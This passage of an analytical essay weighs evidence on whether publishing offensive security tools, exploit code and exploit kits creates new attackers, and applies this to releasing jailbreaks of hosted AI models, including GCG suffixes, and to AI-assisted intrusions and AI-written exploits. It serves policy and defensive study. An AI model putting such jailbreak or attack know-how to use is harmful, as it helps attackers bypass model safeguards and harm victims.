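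The dispute intensified again in 2019. By then, penetration testers were publishing many more kinds of program, known as offensive security tools. Some break into a machine, while others steal passwords or control a machine after a break-in. Andrew Thompson, who worked for the security company FireEye, argued that unrestricted release did more harm than good. In *Adding to the Dialogue*, daniel-infosec writes that Thompson could cite his employer's records of real break-ins, in which attackers had used tools such as Empire and Mimikatz.

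Thompson's opponents thought the question was old. *Misconceptions Regarding "Offensive Security Tools"* (2019) compared it with earlier fights over export controls on encryption and over publishing software flaws, and objected that Thompson offered hardly any real solutions. The security researcher Amit Serper, quoted in Miessler's *Comparing Offensive Security Tooling and Gun Control*, said that state-backed groups deprived of Empire would build something unknown themselves. Defenders would then face a tool they had never been able to study.

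Northcutt made the same argument in 2004, and daniel-infosec answered it well by pointing out that attackers who have to write their own tools spend time and money on them that they could have used elsewhere. Publication can therefore help even attackers who could manage without it. In *Security community tools help intruders*, Bejtlich added that the most capable groups are few and don't attack everybody, whereas any criminal can use a published tool. He also argued that when many groups use the same tool, investigators find it harder to tell who was responsible for an attack.

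Bejtlich doubted that anyone could persuade researchers to keep their tools private, and asked them to publish ways of detecting each tool alongside it. Detection methods only help organisations that can act on them. Miessler cited a tweet about a 2018 Gartner study in which 35% of organisations with a chief information officer had no cybersecurity staff. He favoured releasing a tool where defenders could learn from it, and was willing to discuss controls where they could not. By this test, jailbreaks of hosted models are better candidates for release than most attack tools, because the operator can respond centrally.

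### Which tools attackers adopted

Litvak (2020), a researcher at the security company Intezer, remarked in *VB2020* that there was very little evidence for either side of the dispute. He tried to supply some by mapping which attackers used which open-source tools. He compiled the tools in many configurations to see what their code looked like in a finished program, then searched for that code in a database of millions of malware samples. For tools written as scripts, he relied on security companies' reports. ZDNet's *Malware gangs love open source offensive hacking tools* (2020) reports a total of 129 tools, but The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights* (2020) gives 80 compiled projects and 29 scripts, which add up to 109.

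Litvak found users of these tools at every level, from minor criminal gangs to government-backed groups. They most often adopted remote access tools, which control a machine from a distance, and libraries for hiding code in another program's memory. Mimikatz was the dominant tool for moving from one machine to others on the same network.

Attackers seemed less likely to use a tool if it required more skill or if they had better alternatives. They rarely used tools that took a deeper understanding to operate, even obviously powerful ones. They also had little interest in public tools for stealing passwords, which Litvak attributed to the better ones for sale on criminal forums. Both findings fit the entry model's predictions.

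Litvak suggested that researchers deliberately make their tools more complicated, or build in unusual values that defenders can look for. Mimikatz, for instance, can forge a login ticket that lasts ten years by default, which is conspicuously long. A stored jailbreak can't be made harder to use by adding complexity, but a GCG suffix is already easy to spot.

According to The Daily Swig, Litvak divided the tools' users into three levels. The least skilled pasted in code without really understanding it and forgot to remove telltale text. Those at the middle level, mostly criminals, knew how the tools worked and could adapt them. The most sophisticated groups, many of them government-backed, incorporated public tools into their own. One of these groups, Turla, had used Metasploit for two years in the first stage of its break-ins. Litvak thought this gave the group anonymity, since a failed attempt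 left only traces of a program that anybody might have used.

Turla evidently didn't need Metasploit to start attacking. The people who pasted code they didn't understand are more plausible newcomers, because many of them probably couldn't have written it. But the map includes only people who made malware that a security company later found. It doesn't show whether they were attacking before the tools came out or could have bought a substitute.

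### Public tools in 2025 and 2026

Attackers have kept using these tools. In 2020, the security company Recorded Future found more than 10,000 servers controlling malware. Cobalt Strike, a commercial testing tool, accounted for 1,441 of them and Metasploit for 1,122, as TechRadar reported in *Cybercriminals are turning security tools into a means of attack*. In Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review*, Cobalt Strike made up about half of all detections of offensive security tools and Metasploit held its position, while several less familiar tools grew quickly. The company warns that comparisons between years are unreliable because it keeps adding new ways of detecting tools.

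A wide range of attackers use ready-made tools. *Obtain Capabilities* (2020), a catalogue page that the research organisation MITRE updated in May 2026, lists more than 100 groups and campaigns that obtained such tools, though some of the tools were ordinary programs for managing computers. Many of the groups are backed by governments or are long-established criminal gangs.

Criminals can adopt new attack tools quickly. AdaptixC2 is a free program for controlling machines after a break-in that its developers offer to security professionals. The Record reports that the security company Silent Push saw attackers using it in August 2025 to deliver malware strongly associated with Russian ransomware gangs. The security team Unit 42 found two infections and was highly confident that the attackers in one of them had used AI to generate code. However, Silent Push has moderate confidence that AdaptixC2's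 main developer has meaningful ties to the Russian criminal underground, so this may not be a simple case of criminals adopting a defender's tool.

AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes the most informative recent case about unskilled attackers. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking individual or small group got into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries. The attackers looked for devices whose login pages were open to the internet and tried commonly reused passwords. They used at least two commercial AI services to plan the attacks and write scripts. Once inside, they relied on public tools, including Mimikatz and Meterpreter, Metasploit's best-known payload. They stole the complete password databases of several organisations.

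The attackers had left their plans, notes and code on an open server, so AWS's investigators could judge their ability unusually well. The attackers could run standard tools but could not compile an exploit or work out why one had failed. They tried to exploit several known software flaws and mostly failed, because the targets had installed patches or were running versions without the flaw. When a network was well defended, they moved on to an easier one.

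AWS thinks that an operation of this size would once have needed a larger and more skilled team. If so, AI and public tools together made a low-skilled group far more dangerous. But Mimikatz and Metasploit had already been free for many years, and the change was that an AI service could explain how to use them. The tools alone had apparently not reduced m enough for these attackers to run an operation of this size. It is also unclear whether the attackers were new to crime or had run smaller operations before.

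Other attackers seem to use AI more to save effort. In the first half of 2026, Recorded Future (2026) mostly saw them add AI to their existing methods rather than run fully autonomous attacks.

### Newcomers and existing attackers

The evidence that public tools save existing attackers effort is much better than the evidence that they create new attackers. Turla and the other government-backed groups in Litvak's map and MITRE's list could attack without them. The honeypot study, despite its faults, suggests that some people were organised enough to use a new exploit almost at once. Counting the criminals who use a public tool will therefore overstate how many of them needed it. Releasing a tool may still do harm, because existing attackers may do more damage with the time they save.

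Newcomers are harder to find in these records, partly because a beginner who attacks one victim is unlikely to reach a honeypot or appear in a report on a named group. Ready-made tools do seem to help some low-skilled attackers, such as the people at the bottom of Litvak's scale and the group that AWS found. In both cases the tools had to be easy to use, and the group that AWS found succeeded only where the defences were poor.

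A stored jailbreak is easier to use than anything in Metasploit, so it could reach people whom Metasploit did not. But an exploit can give its user control of a machine, while a jailbreak only produces an answer, which may still take skill to turn into harm. A beginner who uses a jailbreak to get working code from a chatbot could get stuck where the attackers in the AWS case did, when the code fails on a real target. AI models can now help with that problem too, so a jailbreak that works on a leading model could be more useful to a beginner than Metasploit was in 2004.

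## Published exploit code and the volume of attacks

Attackers' use of Metasploit doesn't show how many attacks they would have made without it. To estimate this, other researchers have counted attacks before and after a flaw became public, or compared flaws that were disclosed in different ways. Two of their results seem to conflict, since one study found that full disclosure left the total number of attacks unchanged, while another found nearly 15 times as much attack activity on flaws with public exploit code.

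### Attacks before and after disclosure

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, started from a model much like the entry model. An attacker has time for K attempts. Each costs a, and brings in g if it hits a machine that still has the flaw. If a share v of machines still have it, attacking is worthwhile when:

K(gv − a) > F

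F is the one-off cost of writing the exploit or getting it from somebody else, so it corresponds to c + m in the entry model. Publication lowers F and makes more attackers aware of the flaw, but it also warns users. A patch lowers v as people install it, but it may also help attackers work out what the flaw was. Theory alone can't show which effect is larger, so Arora and colleagues used data.

They used nine weeks of recordings from 14 honeypots, spread between November 2002 and December 2003. They picked 328 flaws at random from a public catalogue and searched the recorded traffic for attempts to exploit each one. In each week, a flaw was secret, published without a patch, or patched. The table shows the change in attacks per machine per day when a flaw moved from one status to another. The first column of figures compares each change with what happened to other flaws over the same period.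 The second comes from a regression that also allows for lasting differences between flaws and between the honeypots' two locations.

| Change in status | Simple comparison | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| Secret to published, no patch | +0.74 | +0.11 |
| Published to patched | −0.48 | +0.17 |
| Secret to published and patched together | +0.25 | +0.28 |

The estimated effect of patching an already public flaw is positive under one method and negative under the other, so it would be unwise to rely on either figure. A third analysis, which accounted for the time since each event, again found fewer attacks on patched flaws than on public, unpatched ones. Only 44 of the 328 flaws were attacked, which probably explains some of the variation in the estimates.

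The result in the last row is steadier. Attacks rose when a vendor patched a flaw that nobody had announced before. Arora and colleagues attribute the rise to attackers learning from the patch itself while many users are slow to install it. The timing is consistent with this explanation, since the first attack came an average of 16 days after publication if a patch came out with the announcement, and 40 days after if there was no patch.

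Attackers sometimes already have an exploit when a flaw becomes public. *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2013) describes a search for such cases that the two first published in 2012. They used records from 11 million Windows computers whose owners shared data with the security company Symantec. For malicious files that Symantec had linked to a known flaw, they looked up when each file first appeared on any of the computers. They found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, including 11 that were not previously known to have been used that early. Attackers used the flaws for an average of 312 days before disclosure, with a range of 19 days to 30 months. The true average may be higher, because the records began only in February 2008.

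Before disclosure, 15 of the 18 flaws had affected fewer than 1,000 of the computers. Afterwards, between 183 and 85,000 more malicious files exploiting them turned up each day. Bilge and Dumitras call this an increase in attacks of up to five orders of magnitude, or 100,000-fold.

However, they counted distinct files, and malware writers often repackage the same program, which produces new files without new attackers or victims. Bilge and Dumitras doubted that repackaging alone could explain such a large increase, and thought it more likely that other malware writers had copied exploits that worked. Their method may also exaggerate the rise, because it could only find files that Symantec's software eventually detected. It would miss an early file that vanished before Symantec knew what to look for. The study also had no comparison group of flaws that stayed secret.

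Even so, a 100,000-fold rise is large enough to allow for a lot of error. Probably only a few people used these exploits for months, and many others started after disclosure. The 312 days are also evidence against relying on secrecy for protection, since somebody was using these flaws the whole time.

### Full disclosure compared with coordinated disclosure

Nearly every flaw that researchers find becomes public eventually, so it may be more useful to compare ways of publishing. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compares flaws made public through full disclosure with those that went through "limited" disclosure, its term for coordinated disclosure. The study used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms. According to Bhattacharya's summary of the study for a university seminar, the alerts date from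 2006 and 2007, and the firms were clients of one security provider.

Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more firms. It also raised the chance that a firm would suffer its first attack on any given day. But the total number of attacks was about the same for both routes, so each affected firm must have seen fewer attacks on average under full disclosure.

Attacks on fully disclosed flaws started and ended sooner. In an article for the LSE's business blog, Mitra and Ransbotham attributed the earlier end to defenders deploying countermeasures faster, which led attackers to move on to other flaws. For this reason, they declined to conclude that limited disclosure was better. They also found that full disclosure had a larger effect when many flaws were disclosed at once. Attackers may have been choosing times when security staff were overstretched.

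The people who found these flaws chose how to disclose them and may have chosen differently for serious flaws than for minor ones. Mitra and Ransbotham adjusted for the flaw characteristics recorded in a national database, which reduces the differences between the groups but can't remove all of them.

### The fifteen-fold gap

*Prioritization to Prediction* (2021), by Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute, covers almost 60,000 flaws published from 2017 to 2020. Kenna supplied records of how quickly nearly 500 organisations fixed them, and the security company Fortinet contributed records of attacks its devices detected.

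Public exploit code existed for 6.5% of the flaws, attackers had used 3.7%, and both were true of 1.3%. So attackers had used 20% of the flaws with public code and about 2.6% of those without. Among the flaws attackers used, there was nearly 15 times as much activity against those with public code, across 6 times as many organisations. For flaws that let an attacker run programs on a machine remotely, there was nearly 30 times as much activity.

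The flaws in the two groups were different to begin with, so these ratios don't isolate the effect of publishing code. A flaw that gives an attacker full control of a widely used product attracts both criminals and researchers looking for something worth demonstrating. Suppose that 20 flaws in popular products draw 100 attacks each, that 80 flaws in obscure products draw one each, and that researchers write exploit code for 16 of the first set and 4 of the second. Even if the code has no effect, the flaws with code will average about 80 attacks and the others about 6, a 13-fold gap from selection alone. I'd be surprised if published code caused none of the real gap, but we can't tell how much from the ratio.

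The timing result has a different weakness, because Kenna and Cyentia measured exploitation from the date of the patch. They found that exploitation came 98 days earlier on average when exploit code appeared before the patch, and an earlier volume had put the shift at 47 days. For example, two flaws could both become public on 1 January, with exploit code on 10 January and attacks from 1 February. If one vendor releases a patch on 5 January and the other on 11 February, attacks begin 27 days after the first patch and 10 days before the second. That is a shift of 37 days, even though the attackers behaved identically. Some of the 98 days must come from late patches. Researchers may also publish code early because somebody has noticed attacks under way.

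The same problem affects the finding about defenders. Organisations took 63 days on average to fix flaws when exploit code came out before the patch, and 53 days when the patch came first. Kenna and Cyentia concluded that early code does not speed up repairs. But they counted from the day the flaw became public, so the count can include days when no patch existed. Organisations may have moved faster than usual once the late patch arrived and still finished 10 days behind. Signatures for detecting the attacks also tended to come out more slowly when code preceded the patch. A late patch explains that delay less easily, though badly coordinated disclosures might be slow in every respect.

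Kenna, which commissioned the study, sold software that helps companies decide which flaws to fix first, so it had a commercial interest in showing that a small, identifiable group of flaws causes most of the trouble. That is a reason to be cautious about the report's broader suggestion that publicly releasing exploits at all helps attackers more than defenders, though not a reason to doubt the counts.

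### Why the two results can both be right

Mitra and Ransbotham compared two routes for making flaws public. Many flaws on the coordinated route presumably got public exploit code eventually, so their study is little help in predicting what would happen if nobody ever published any. Kenna and Cyentia compared flaws that had public code with flaws that had none, whatever route they took. The unchanged total in the first comparison and the 15-fold gap in the second can both be true, particularly if much of that gap reflects which flaws people find interesting.

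The two studies do agree that attacks reached more organisations and came earlier, subject to the reservations above about how Kenna and Cyentia measured timing. Kenna and Cyentia found a 15-fold difference in activity and a 6-fold difference in the number of organisations, so activity per organisation differed by only about 2.5 times. Most of their gap in activity therefore also comes from attacks reaching more organisations.

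*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) comes closer to separating the supply of exploit code from its use. The study examines Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave a group of large US firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding software flaws. The firms began disclosing many more flaws in their own products. The number of these firms' flaws with public exploit code rose by about two thirds relative to 26 other large firms outside China, but the number that attackers exploited within three months stayed at about 6.5 a month.

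The added flaws scored as high as earlier ones on a standard system for predicting exploitation. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and pick the most rewarding flaws. If so, more published code mostly gives them more to choose from. The counts rule out a doubling of exploited flaws, but they are too small to rule out a moderate rise. A flaw also counts only once, whether attackers used it against one victim or a million.

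### Attacks and attackers

None of these studies counted people. What each one did count limits what it can say about newcomers.

| Study | What it counted | What it suggests about attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | Attempts against 14 decoy computers | Nothing about how many there were |
| Bilge and Dumitras | Distinct malicious files | A few had the exploits early, and others probably copied them |
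| Mitra and Ransbotham | Alerts, and firms attacked | They moved on sooner after full disclosure |
| Kenna and Cyentia | Detections, and organisations reporting them | Nothing about how many there were |
| Mosk | Flaws with at least one known attack | They did not use most of the added code |

Arora and colleagues assume in their model that every attacker makes the same number of attempts, so more attacks can only mean more attackers. In practice, the number of attempts varies enormously. One criminal with a network of hijacked computers can reach six times as many organisations as before without anyone else joining in, and the Metasploit honeypot study pointed to organised groups of roughly that kind. Of the five studies, Bilge and Dumitras's provides the best evidence that publication brought in additional people. But those people may have been experienced criminals who lacked one particular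 exploit, which would be a much smaller change than people attacking for the first time.

### How quickly exploitation follows disclosure

Security companies often report that the time between disclosure and attack has fallen sharply. Google's Mandiant unit publishes one series, most recently in *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), and Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the earlier figures. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) reproduces another series from the Zero Day Clock, a public dashboard. VulnCheck, which sells data on exploited flaws, publishes its own count in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026). Luxembourg's computer incident centre did the calculation from open records in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026).

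| Source | Measure | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Kutscher; Help Net Security | Mean, patch to exploitation | 63 in 2018, −1 in 2024, −7 in 2025 |
| *Certifying Ghosts* | Median, disclosure to first exploit | 771 in 2018, 0 in 2025–2026 |
| Garrity | Median, publication to known exploitation | 120 in 2025, 80 in early 2026 |
| Bonhomme and Dulaunoy | Median, disclosure to evidence of exploitation | 298, for flaws of all ages |

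The answers range from a week before the patch to most of a year after disclosure because the sources measure different things. A mean can be negative if attackers secretly exploited a few flaws long before the patch, even when most exploitation comes after it. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's median excludes flaws exploited before disclosure and flaws that a catalogue added in bulk, and it includes old flaws that attackers began exploiting years after disclosure.

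Some of the exploitation dates are also wrong. In Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's first attempt, 40% of them were actually the dates on which somebody had published exploit code, because a data collector had filed the two together. Correcting this reduced the number of flaws "exploited before disclosure" from 458 to 86. The Zero Day Clock has likewise drawn on collections of published exploits, so part of the collapse it shows may reflect researchers publishing faster.

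Disclosure can't cause attacks that begin before it, so a rise in secret exploitation would not be evidence against publishing. Garrity's *State of Exploitation 2026* also shows no steady rise. The share of exploited flaws that attackers were using by the day of publication rose from 23.6% in 2024 to about 29% in 2025, then fell to 23.4% in the first half of 2026.

The number of flaws that attackers began using within 31 days of publication was also steady, at about 200 in the first half of 2026, although 45% more flaws were published than in the previous six months. Rapid7 (2026) found a sharper change among serious flaws, where the number of new ones confirmed as exploited rose from 71 in 2024 to 146 in 2025. Attackers seem to be getting faster at using the flaws they choose, but there is less evidence that they are choosing many more.

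### Exploits written by AI

AI models can now write some exploits themselves. Mosk cites a test on 898 real flaws that people would otherwise have needed considerable skill to exploit. Claude Mythos Preview produced working exploits for 157 of them (17%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so for 120 (13%).

AI models also write many exploits that don't work. VulnCheck (2026) tracked more than 14,400 exploits for flaws published in 2025. The number of flaws that got an exploit in the same year grew by 16.5%, and much of this growth came from AI-generated code, some of it broken or misleading. A beginner who downloads such code may waste a day on it. Counting published exploits therefore overstates how many attacks have become easier.

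Serious criminals also don't always need public code. About a third of the 2025 flaws that ransomware gangs used still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026. More than half first became known because attackers were already using them.

Arora and colleagues noticed that a patch can give attackers a clue to the flaw it fixes, and AI may matter most in helping attackers use that clue. *PoCEvolve* (2026), which describes a system that generates exploits from patches, examined 26,803 flaws with a public fix on GitHub. For 97.1% of them, the developers had posted the fix before anyone announced the flaw, with a median gap of 18 days. In the past, an attacker had to notice the change, understand it and write the exploit by hand. As models take over that work, withholding a finished exploit will delay attackers less, because the patch will be nearly as useful.

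Defenders can also use published exploits. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026) turns them into rules for finding attacks in a company's logs. For 33 flaws, exploit code had been public for a median of 22 days before anyone published a detection rule. During that time the code was useful mainly to attackers, but a defender able to convert it automatically could have used it to detect attacks.

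Little evidence so far suggests that AI has changed the overall level of exploitation. Garrity found that attackers had used 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI's help, or 1.3%, about the same share as for other flaws. Kutscher did not consider 2025 a year in which breaches resulted directly from AI. Both assessments cover a period before most people had access to the strongest models, and people often discover exploitation months after it happens.

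### Whether a fix exists at release

The effect of publishing an exploit seems to depend most on whether people can protect themselves when it comes out. A newcomer who downloads the code can use it against everyone who has the software if there is no patch, but only against the shrinking group who haven't installed the patch if there is one. Nearly all the evidence here fits this, including the higher attack rates that Arora and colleagues found for public, unpatched flaws. Mosk's added flaws are a hopeful case because companies found them in their own products and usually published them with a fix.

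Organisations can take a long time to install a patch after its release. In Kenna and Cyentia's data, they took about 22 days to fix half of their flaws in Google and Microsoft software, and about 900 days to fix half of those in Linux and SAP software. Publishing an exploit the day after the patch would therefore leave most machines exposed for weeks in the first case and for years in the second.

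With a hosted model this delay almost disappears, since the operator updates the service for everyone at once. The operator also doesn't have to publish the change, so attackers have no patch to study. They can still probe the service to see what it blocks.

A software patch usually removes the flaw, so the published exploit and close variations of it stop working. Blocking a list of published jailbreaks can be a weaker fix, because edited copies may still work, as they did after OpenAI's 2023 update. Before treating a set of attacks as safe to publish, it would make sense to check that the updated service also refuses reworded versions. If it refuses only the exact strings, people who edit the published attacks can still use them.

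People who neglect to patch ordinary software are usually the victims when it is attacked, so they have a reason to install the update eventually, while an attacker who has downloaded a model has no reason to update it. Businesses that run chatbots on open-weight models are closer to ordinary software users, since each business must install the new model or filter on its own.

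## Exploit kits and the release of the Mirai source code

Someone who downloads exploit code for a web browser still needs a server to deliver it, visitors to attack, malware to install on their computers, and another exploit once the browser's maker fixes the flaw. Criminal suppliers have sold much of this as a package since about 2006, and in 2016 the Mirai program's creator released a complete package for free. These packages are a better test than a single exploit of whether ready-made attacks let people attack who otherwise could not.

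### The exploit kit business

An exploit kit is a program that runs on a web server and attacks the browsers of people who visit. It checks each visitor's browser and plug-ins, such as Flash or Java, and sends a matching exploit. If the exploit works, the visitor's computer downloads and runs malware supplied by the kit's customer. The customer also brings the victims, often by breaking into ordinary websites and redirecting their visitors. The seller keeps the exploits up to date, and some sellers run the servers too.

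In the entry model, an exploit kit replaces most of m, the attacker's own skill and hours, with a fee. *Inside black hole part 1* (Szappanos, 2012) lists fees for Blackhole, the leading kit of its time, ranging from $50 for a one-day test to $1,500 for a year's licence.

Buyers of exploit kits don't seem to have been paying for the newest exploits. *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk* (Allodi, 2018) describes a Russian criminal market that Allodi joined under a false identity. Half of the exploits in kits reached that market more than nine months after the flaw became public, while the median for exploits sold separately was 75 days. Yet advertisements for kits drew about ten times as many replies. Few people sold kits, because customers had to trust the seller to keep the service running throughout the contract.

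To find out what exploit kits delivered, Grier, Ballard and colleagues studied 77,000 web addresses that Google's Safe Browsing service had identified as malicious (*Manufacturing Compromise*, 2012). For each address, they knew which site finally attacked the visitor and what malware it installed. They added malware from a second list of known kit servers, then ran the combined set of more than 10,000 different files in a sealed environment to see what each file did.

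Of the domains that victims visited first, more than 47% led to an exploit kit, and Blackhole alone accounted for 28%. Nearly all the others led straight to a malware file. The researchers couldn't tell whether a kit had been involved in those cases, so the true share may be much higher.

The attacks installed at least 32 families of malware. Many stole passwords and bank details, posed as antivirus software, or installed further malware for paying clients. The email attachments that Grier and colleagues collected for comparison contained only six families, mostly worms that were nearly nine years old. Blackhole delivered the widest range of malware, while 92% of the domains leading to Incognito, its nearest rival, installed the same password stealer.

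This variety suggests that many customers used the kits, each with their own way of making money. But Grier and colleagues did not count customers, and an experienced criminal with good malware had as much reason to rent a kit as a beginner did.

Running a kit also took constant work. The domains that hosted a kit stayed active for a median of 2.5 hours, so an attacker who had only the exploits would have needed new domains several times a day. People who rented a Blackhole server left that work to the seller. Some services also found the victims, paying website owners between $0.80 and $3.00 per thousand visits, so their customers only had to supply the malware.

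### A free copy of Blackhole

In May 2011 a copy of the Blackhole exploit kit appeared on underground forums and file-sharing sites. In SC Magazine's *BlackHole exploit kit now available for free*, the security executive Aviv Raff warned that even less talented criminals could now get it. HD Moore, the founder of Metasploit, thought the leak mattered less than the leak of Zeus, a malware kit whose complete source code had come out a few weeks earlier. Blackhole's seller had scrambled the code and set it up for one user, so other people would find it hard to modify and would get no updates.

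Szappanos records that the leaked kit did not lead to the many new kits some security experts had expected. The program checked whether it was on one of 28 listed servers and would not run anywhere else. The seller had also replaced its function names with meaningless codes. Szappanos worked out how most of the program operated but could not produce a version that ran. Paying customers, meanwhile, received seven new versions between June 2011 and July 2012.

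The leaked exploits would also have become outdated, though perhaps not very fast. In *MalwareLab*, Allodi, Kotov and Massacci tested ten other leaked kits, released between 2007 and 2011, on computers with software from 2005 to 2013. Most of the kits worked mainly on software from before 2010. Two of them, Crimepack and Shaman's Dream, still infected some machines with software from 2010 to 2012, but none of the kits were useful against newer software. Since many people ran software that was several years old, an abandoned kit could have kept infecting computers for some time. The lock on Blackhole therefore probably did more than the age of its exploits to prevent a flood of attacks in 2011. Attackers who reused its old PDF and Java exploits in 2015 had limited success, according to Security Affairs' *Blackhole Exploit Kit Resurfaces in the wild*.

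### Customers who lost their supplier

Police in Russia arrested Blackhole's author, known as Paunch, in early October 2013. Subscribers had been receiving daily updates with small changes to get the kit past antivirus software. CRN's *Banking Malware Botnet Operators Switch To New Attack Kit* describes how these updates stopped at once. A website that disguised the kit's code also went offline. Cisco Talos' *Sweet Orange exploit kit was new king* reports that use of Blackhole fell almost to zero within a couple of weeks, when its exploits were only about ten days out of date. Most of the exploits presumably still worked on many computers, so customers probably left because they had lost the disguise and the hosting.

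Dell SecureWorks' *Cutwail spam swapping Blackhole for Magnitude exploit kit* reports that one group of customers, which sent its spam through a network of hijacked computers called Cutwail, soon switched to a rival kit. Others seem to have paused. An article on Information Security Buzz reported no major spam campaigns using Blackhole or any similar kit in the two weeks after the arrest. That is hard to reconcile with the Cutwail group's quick switch unless its campaign was fairly small.

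Experts quoted by Lemos (2013) expected the reported arrest of the Blackhole exploit kit's creators to have little effect beyond sending criminals a message. That looks wrong for at least the first several months. By mid-2014, the number of active exploit kits had fallen by 87%, and no rival had taken Blackhole's place, according to Cisco (2014).

A stronger kit, Angler, eventually did, and it vanished in June 2016. Biasini, a researcher at Cisco Talos, noted that Angler disappeared within a week of when a group was arrested in Russia, accused of using malware called Lurk to steal about $45 million from banks. A Kaspersky investigator told The Register (2016) that the two operations shared infrastructure and that the Lurk group had apparently rented out Angler as a side business.

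Most of the large networks that had been sending victims to Angler moved to two other kits, RIG and Neutrino. Neutrino's operators doubled its monthly price to $7,000 (Loeb, 2016), so they evidently thought customers had few alternatives. But RIG and Neutrino replaced only a small part of the lost traffic. Proofpoint's *Is Angler EK Sleeping with the Fishes?* (2016) found that traffic from all exploit kits fell by 96% between early April and mid-June, and that two major groups seemed to have suspended their campaigns. Up to three-quarters of the remaining traffic came from Neutrino installing a single kind of ransomware.

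The arrests may not explain all of this. Angler's traffic had begun to drop sharply by mid-May, and Nuclear, another large kit, disappeared around the same time, after security companies published research on it.

Still, none of these accounts describes customers who responded by writing their own exploits. Those whom researchers could follow found another supplier or stopped, at least for a while. This is better evidence than anything from Metasploit that some people attack only because somebody else has done the technical work. It doesn't prove that they couldn't do that work themselves, since a skilled group may rent a kit for the same reason that a company rents software. The traffic figures also leave out anyone who switched to another method, such as emailing infected documents.

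### The work-averse attacker

Even a capable attacker may have good reason not to write a new exploit. In *The Work-Averse Cyber Attacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams consider when a new exploit is worth developing for someone who attacks internet users in general.

Of N computers, a share θ has software that the attacker can already exploit. This number shrinks as people install patches and antivirus products learn to recognise the attack. If λ is the combined rate at which this happens, the number still open to attack at time t is:

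N(t) = Nθe^(−λt)

The attacker can pay a fixed cost, C, to develop an exploit for another flaw. This raises the share of computers within reach from θ to θ′, and the added computers start being patched against it only after the attacker begins using it, at time T. If each computer brings in r on average, expected income at a later time t is:

rN[θe^(−λt) + (θ′ − θ)e^(−λ(t−T))]

The first part comes from the old exploits, which cost almost nothing to keep using, and the second from the new one. Planning a whole series of updates has no general formula as its solution, so Allodi and colleagues solve the problem for an attacker who thinks only about the next one. With δ as the rate at which the attacker discounts future income, this person puts off the new exploit indefinitely if:

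C/(rN) > δ(θ′ − θ)/(λ + δ)

In other words, the exploit costs too much for the number of extra computers it would reach. Allodi and colleagues then add a more realistic assumption, that the attacker stops waiting once further delay is worth less than the income from a single computer. The best time to update is then:

T* = (1/δ) log[C/r − δ(θ′ − θ)N/(λ + δ)]

The attacker waits longer if the exploit is more expensive, and less time if more computers become newly reachable. The formula gives a definite date only because of the added assumption, without which the same attacker would wait forever.

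The model leads to three predictions:

- Attackers will use only one reliable exploit for each version of a program, because a second would reach the same computers.
- Given two equally popular programs, they will prefer the one with the flaw that is easier to exploit.
- At ordinary discount rates, they will wait more than 100 days before bringing in a new exploit.

Allodi and colleagues tested these predictions with up to three years of data from more than a million computers that ran Symantec's security software. Each of their 2.57 million records describes a group of similar computers that received one attack and later another, and lists the time between the two attacks and the flaw each one used.

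The second attack usually used the same flaw as the first. It was more likely to use a new one only after more than two years, and complete turnover took three to four years. Among pairs of attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% still used the same exploit.

Attackers also seldom used two exploits against one version of a program. The apparent exception, Internet Explorer, was due to a single pair of flaws, and the second exploit was mostly a rearranged copy of the first. The model allows for this because the second exploit took almost no extra effort. The results for server software were inconclusive. A regression that included the delay, the difficulty and impact of the new flaw, and the type and location of the computers explained only about 13% of the variation in how many machines were attacked.

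Symantec's records contain only attacks that its software recognised, which probably makes attackers look slower to update than they are. The records also don't identify the attackers, which is a more serious problem for judging whether new people have started attacking. If a computer receives the same attack twice, two years apart, one person may have seen no need to update, or the second attack may have come from a beginner who had just rented an old kit. The slow turnover is therefore consistent with either a fixed group of experienced attackers who update slowly or a steady stream of newcomers using their tools.

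### What a free attack adds

Publishing a finished exploit removes most of C, but it doesn't increase the number of computers open to attack. Suppose an attacker's existing tool works on 200,000 computers, and a free exploit works on those and 10,000 more. That attacker gains 10,000 computers, while someone with no tool gains all 210,000 if they can also arrange the servers, the victims and the malware. The people with the most to gain from a free exploit are therefore the least likely to have everything else they need.

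The same applies to jailbreaks up to a point. A person with a working jailbreak gains little from a second one that unlocks the same answers. But once a hosted model's operator reliably blocks the first, even an experienced attacker needs a replacement. A free source of new jailbreaks could therefore be useful to both experienced attackers and beginners, though an archive that nobody updates would soon be of little use to either.

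### What happened after the Mirai release

Mirai took over internet-connected devices such as security cameras, video recorders and home routers. Its operator could then launch a denial-of-service attack by ordering them all to send traffic to one target until it stopped responding. Infected devices spread the malware without needing a software flaw, by searching the internet for similar devices and trying a short list of factory-set passwords, which worked where owners had never changed them.

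*Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) traces Mirai over the seven months after it appeared on 1 August 2016. The botnet infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and soon controlled between 200,000 and 300,000. In September it hit the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs with one of the largest attacks on record. On 30 September Mirai's source code appeared on a public hacking forum.

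The researchers collected 1,028 samples of Mirai and traced the servers that controlled them. By the end of February 2017, they had found 33 groups of servers that shared no infrastructure, and 48 different password lists. They also recorded 15,194 attacks on 5,046 targets from late September. Some operators were attacking each other, since 47 of the 484 addresses that issued attack commands were also targets of Mirai attacks.

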